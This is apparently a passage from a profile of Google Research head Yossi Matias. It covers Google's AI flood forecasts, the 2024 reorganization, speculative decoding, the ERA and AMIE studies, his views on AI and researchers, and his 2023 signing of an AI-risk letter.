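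Nearing and colleagues trained and tested the model on 5,680 gauges. They hid a tenth of the gauges at a time, trained on the others, and then made forecasts for the hidden gauges in years that were also left out of the training data. They compared the results with those of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide forecasting system. Some of the authors work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which operates GloFAS.

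The measure was the F1 score, which combines two rates: the share of predicted floods that happened and the share of actual floods that the model predicted. It is low if either rate is low. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two days of the flood. The researchers sorted floods by return period, so that a five-year flood is one that a river reaches on average once in five years. For predictions of the current day's flow, the AI model compared with GloFAS as follows:

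| Return period | Gauges where the AI model scored higher | Gauges where it scored higher or the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

Ties are common for the rarest floods, probably because each gauge recorded only a handful of them between 1984 and 2021.

The more useful result is that, for floods with return periods of one, two and five years, the AI model's forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. Nearing and colleagues could not compare the two systems' five-day forecasts directly because there was no full-year archive of forecasts from the current version of GloFAS. GloFAS had one advantage in the test, since its operators had already tuned it to some of the rivers and years involved. But the AI model used two additional sources of rainfall data, so its design may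 not account for the whole gain.

Both systems still miss many floods. For five-year floods, the AI model's average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, and GloFAS's from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means that the model catches about one flood in five and that about four in five of its warnings are false. The test was also lenient about flood size, because the researchers set the threshold for a five-year flood separately for the real river and the modelled one. A model that always put the flow at half its true level would lose no points.

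Forecasts for Africa still improved a good deal, with the AI model's forecasts there about as good as the existing ones for Europe. When the paper appeared in March 2024, Google was using the model to publish free seven-day forecasts for rivers in over 80 countries.

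## Head of Google Research since 2024

### The reorganization of April 2024

Google Research had already shrunk by the time Matias took charge of it. In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team, Google Research's main group for neural networks, with DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, to form Google DeepMind. Google Research kept algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. On 18 April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams that built AI models would also move to Google DeepMind. He wanted to put the work that used the most computing power in one place and give product teams a single point of contact for models.

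The Responsible AI teams also left, joining Google DeepMind to be closer to the models, and the teams for computational photography and on-device AI joined a new division for platforms and devices. Google Research kept three areas: computing systems, including quantum computing; foundational machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. James Manyika, the senior vice president who had been running Google Research, would still oversee it, and Matias would report to him as its "dedicated leader". Globes reported that Matias would move to the company's headquarters in Mountain View for the job. He took over in May, according to Tech Brew's *This Google exec says we’re in a ‘golden age’ of tech research*.

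Matias runs a broad research organization but does not control the Gemini models or the Responsible AI teams that moved with the model builders. His researchers build on Gemini, and some of their work reaches the public through it. One example is "generative UI", in which a model builds a small interactive tool in response to a prompt. It appeared in the Gemini app and in Search, both run by other executives.

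Google reorganized Google DeepMind again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, the unit's chief executive, became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and the development of Gemini, while Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found a company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late by then. Matias was not responsible for that model.

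Pichai and Hassabis mentioned neither Google Research nor Matias when they announced the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Later that month, Google's *Featured authors* still listed Manyika as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, and at the start of December Matias's profile still named him as head of Google Research. His job most likely stayed the same. Dean's departure may have affected his unit more, because Dean had been chief scientist of both organizations since 2023.

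In *Google promoting founder of Google Israel R&D to global research chief*, Poulson (2024) reported the appointment alongside Google's dismissal that week of 28 workers over protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google replied that Nimbus "is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Neither Poulson nor Globes reports that Matias had any role in the contract.

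### Speculative decoding

Matias's best-documented research on language models predates his appointment. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) presented a way to make a large language model faster without changing its output. Leviathan and Kalman, who had worked on Duplex, are joint first authors, and Matias is third.

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a complete run of the model. In each run, the processor has to fetch billions of parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so it can check several tokens at once in about the time it needs to produce one. Many tokens are also easy to guess. After "the United States of", even a tiny model will predict "America".

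In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them together in one pass. Chip designers had long used a similar technique, in which a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early.

The check has to allow for chance, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. Let p be the large model's probability for a token and q the draft model's. The program keeps the drafted token if q is no greater than p, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

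Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft model's probability, q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drafted and kept | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Chosen as a replacement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the program keeps A only three quarters of the time (0.6/0.8). It rejects the other quarter, which makes up 20% of all drafts, and replaces those drafts with B, the only token the draft model proposes too rarely. The totals match the large model's probabilities exactly, and the program accepts 0.6 + 0.2 = 80% of the drafts.

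The same holds for any number of tokens. The chance that the draft model proposes a given token and the program keeps it is the smaller of p and q. Where p is larger, the replacements add exactly p − q, because these differences sum to the chance of a rejection. Each token's total chance is therefore p, so a bad draft model can slow the program down but cannot change the output probabilities.

Now suppose the draft model writes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. The large model's pass always supplies one token itself, either a replacement for the first rejected draft or a fifth token if all four pass. The first draft survives with probability 0.8, the second only if the first does too, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

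1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.36.

This assumes that every token is equally easy to guess, independently of the others, which is only roughly true of real text.

Drafting also takes time. If each run of the draft model takes 5% as long as a run of the large one, four drafts add 20%, and the speed-up falls from 3.36 to 2.8. In the paper's experiments the ratio was always below 5%. The large model also does about 49% more arithmetic per token, because it evaluates five positions to produce 3.36 tokens. A server that already uses all its arithmetic capacity would gain little or nothing.

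In their main test, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias used T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, to translate English into German and summarize news articles. The model ran two to three times as fast as it did with the standard software. The draft model can be very crude. They estimated that a simple table that predicts each token from the one before it would speed up translation by 25%.

Other researchers have since improved on the method. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024), a survey, includes three tests on Vicuna-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters. The original version made the model 1.79, 1.31 and 1.80 times as fast, while EAGLE, a newer variant, made it 2.81, 2.14 and 2.53 times as fast. The basic idea works on other models, though with smaller gains than on T5-XXL. The method is still in use. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*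 (2026) cites current instructions for it from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from vLLM, an open-source system for running language models.

### Two results from 2026

Matias is also listed as an author on many of Google Research's recent papers. Two from 2026 each have at least 30 authors, including Manyika, so it is hard to tell what Matias contributed.

The first, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, was published in *Nature*. It introduced Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which automates the writing of scientific programs when a computer can score each attempt. For a forecast of hospital admissions, the score might be the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. A large language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model writes new versions. The versions form a tree, each branching off the program it revises. A search procedure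 selects which branch to extend, so the system can return to an earlier program if the current branch stops improving. The model can also use and combine ideas from published research.

According to the summary on Google Research's profile of Matias, ERA found 40 new methods for analysing data from single cells that outperformed the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines many groups' forecasts. The COVID-19 result is impressive because a single model rarely beats a good combination. But a program can score well on a leaderboard by exploiting quirks in the test data, so its methods may not work as well on new data. Many scientific questions also have no obvious way to score an answer.

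The other paper, in *The Lancet*, describes a test of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a conversational AI system that interviews patients about their symptoms. Between April and November 2025, researchers at one centre enrolled 114 adults who had booked an urgent primary care appointment for a single complaint. The patients talked to AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and their doctors received a transcript and a summary. A physician monitored every conversation and could stop it under rules set in advance.

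Of the 114 patients, 98 completed both the conversation and the appointment. The supervisors never had to stop AMIE, though they noted one hallucination (an invented statement) and added clinical information in five conversations. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it might have changed what they did. Patients were less uniformly positive than the clinical evaluators. The share of favourable ratings ranged from 48% to 96% across the patients' 16 criteria and from 87% to 100% across the evaluators' 17.

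The study, which Alphabet funded, had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It was also small, so although none of the 98 conversations had a safety stop, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Matias's publication list also includes two randomized comparisons of AMIE with primary care doctors, each using 100 simulated cases. In one, specialists judged AMIE's management of patients over several visits to be no worse than the doctors'. In the other, which used video consultations, AMIE matched or beat the doctors at history-taking, diagnosis and management, but the patient actors found the doctors better at building rapport. These studies provide the comparison that the clinic study lacks, but they did not involve real patients. Matias has endorsed the view that trust in clinical AI "cannot be benchmarked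 into existence" and requires prospective studies in real clinics.

### The magic cycle

Matias describes the work of Google Research as a "magic cycle". At a Google event in October 2025, he said that its projects start from real problems, the researchers publish their solutions for peer review, and the company then applies them, which raises the next questions (Buntz, 2025, *Google on how AI will extend researchers*). He told Tech Brew in December 2024 that the cycle was getting shorter because the technology was improving and fields such as education and health care had become more eager to adopt it. In *Google Research 2025*, Matias (2025) wrote that the cycle had accelerated that year.

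Some of Google's own projects have spread quickly. In *James Manyika* (Nuwer, 2026), Manyika said that Google's flood forecasts covered more than 150 countries by June 2026. That was nearly twice as many as in March 2024. Speculative decoding also spread easily, because anyone who runs a language model can add it without retraining.

Progress has been slower in medicine. In 2016 Google researchers published a system that detects diabetic eye disease from images of the retina. A team went to Bangkok in 2017, and Google later ran a study there with about 8,000 patients. By October 2025 the system had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, but few American clinics used it. Katherine Chou, a vice president at Google Research, blamed regulation, payment and clinical workflow, and expected it to take another two or three years to have a large effect in the United States. Matias's claim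 of acceleration is therefore more convincing for software than for medical tools, which need approval and funding.

Tech Brew also asked him about Pichai's remark that AI progress might slow because the "low-hanging fruit is gone". Matias replied that he was looking for large steps anyway, so the opportunity was only growing. Two of his priorities were making language models much more efficient and more factual. In a later paper on hallucinations, he and his colleagues argued that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by identifying gaps in their knowledge. They proposed that a model should express doubt in words that match its internal uncertainty, so that it would not have to either answer confidently or give no answer.

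### Will AI replace researchers?

Matias calls AI an "amplifier of human ingenuity" and expects it to increase the demand for scientists. "We're going to need many more researchers in all disciplines," he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google Research Head Yossi Matias*. He argued that the world would need fewer only if scientists had already answered nearly all their questions. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It automated a difficult task, but he said more people now work on proteins because they can use the predicted shapes to study bigger questions.

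Kantrowitz noted that Matias has an incentive to say this and may be too optimistic, since some companies already planned to use AI to reduce hiring. The argument is also incomplete, because unanswered questions create work for people only if AI cannot take on the next question as well. AlphaFold did one task and left the others to scientists. Google's newer tools do more of the job. AI co-scientist reviews the literature and proposes hypotheses, and ERA writes and tests the models.

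The interviewer for CTech's *Head of Google Research* asked Matias in 2026 whether researchers would still need a doctorate and years of training. He replied that education remained extremely important, but that more people would be able to take part in advanced research. The interviewer then asked what advantage decades of experience would give over a master's degree and these tools. Matias said people would move on to harder problems "that systems cannot solve alone", and that the researcher would define the question.

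That only partly answers the doubt. Earlier in the interview, Matias predicted that every research student would have a "virtual lab" and could take on work that once required very senior researchers, including asking questions and forming hypotheses. If so, these skills will become less scarce. There may be more researchers, as he expects, but long training could still lose much of its value.

Matias told CTech that when AI can produce endless hypotheses, the ability to test them matters more, and that there must be "no cracks" in the scientific method. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on AI co-scientist, told an October 2025 event that the tool could suggest thousands of ideas and that the hard part was choosing which to test. To study ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, a laboratory needs about three months to turn a patient's cells into motor neurons and another 8 to 12 weeks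 to age them.

Buntz also described two early trials of AI co-scientist. Gary Peltz of Stanford used miniature livers grown from human cells to test three drugs it had suggested for liver fibrosis and two he had picked himself. Two of the AI's choices worked, and neither of his did. At Imperial College London, the system took 48 hours to propose a mechanism for the spread of antibiotic resistance that researchers had spent a decade proving. It had access to an earlier paper of theirs that contained clues, and the team found that it struggled with questions where published work contained none. But it ran on Gemini 2.0, which is now several generations old, so current models may not have the same weakness.

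These trials fit Matias's view, because people still had to do the experiments. But verification needs human work only where checking is slow and physical. On the problems that suit ERA, a computer also does the checking, and people choose only the problem, the data and the score.

### Statements on severe AI risk

A short search found only one statement by Matias on severe risks from AI, and it predates his appointment. In September 2023 he confirmed to Wullman, in *'Every young person should grasp the concept of artificial intelligence'*, that he had signed a letter in which more than 1,120 scientists, researchers and executives warned of the "risk of losing control over our civilization". Wullman does not name the letter, but it was probably the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

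Matias said responsibility, not fear, had led him to sign, because AI was "too important to be left without oversight". He was worried about malicious use and unforeseen results, and wanted a global debate that included industry, academia and the public. He did not believe "existential dangers" were "right around the corner", but he thought the speed of progress made it necessary to consider them now. One search query and a reading of the interviews described above found nothing from him on the subject between 2024 and 2026.
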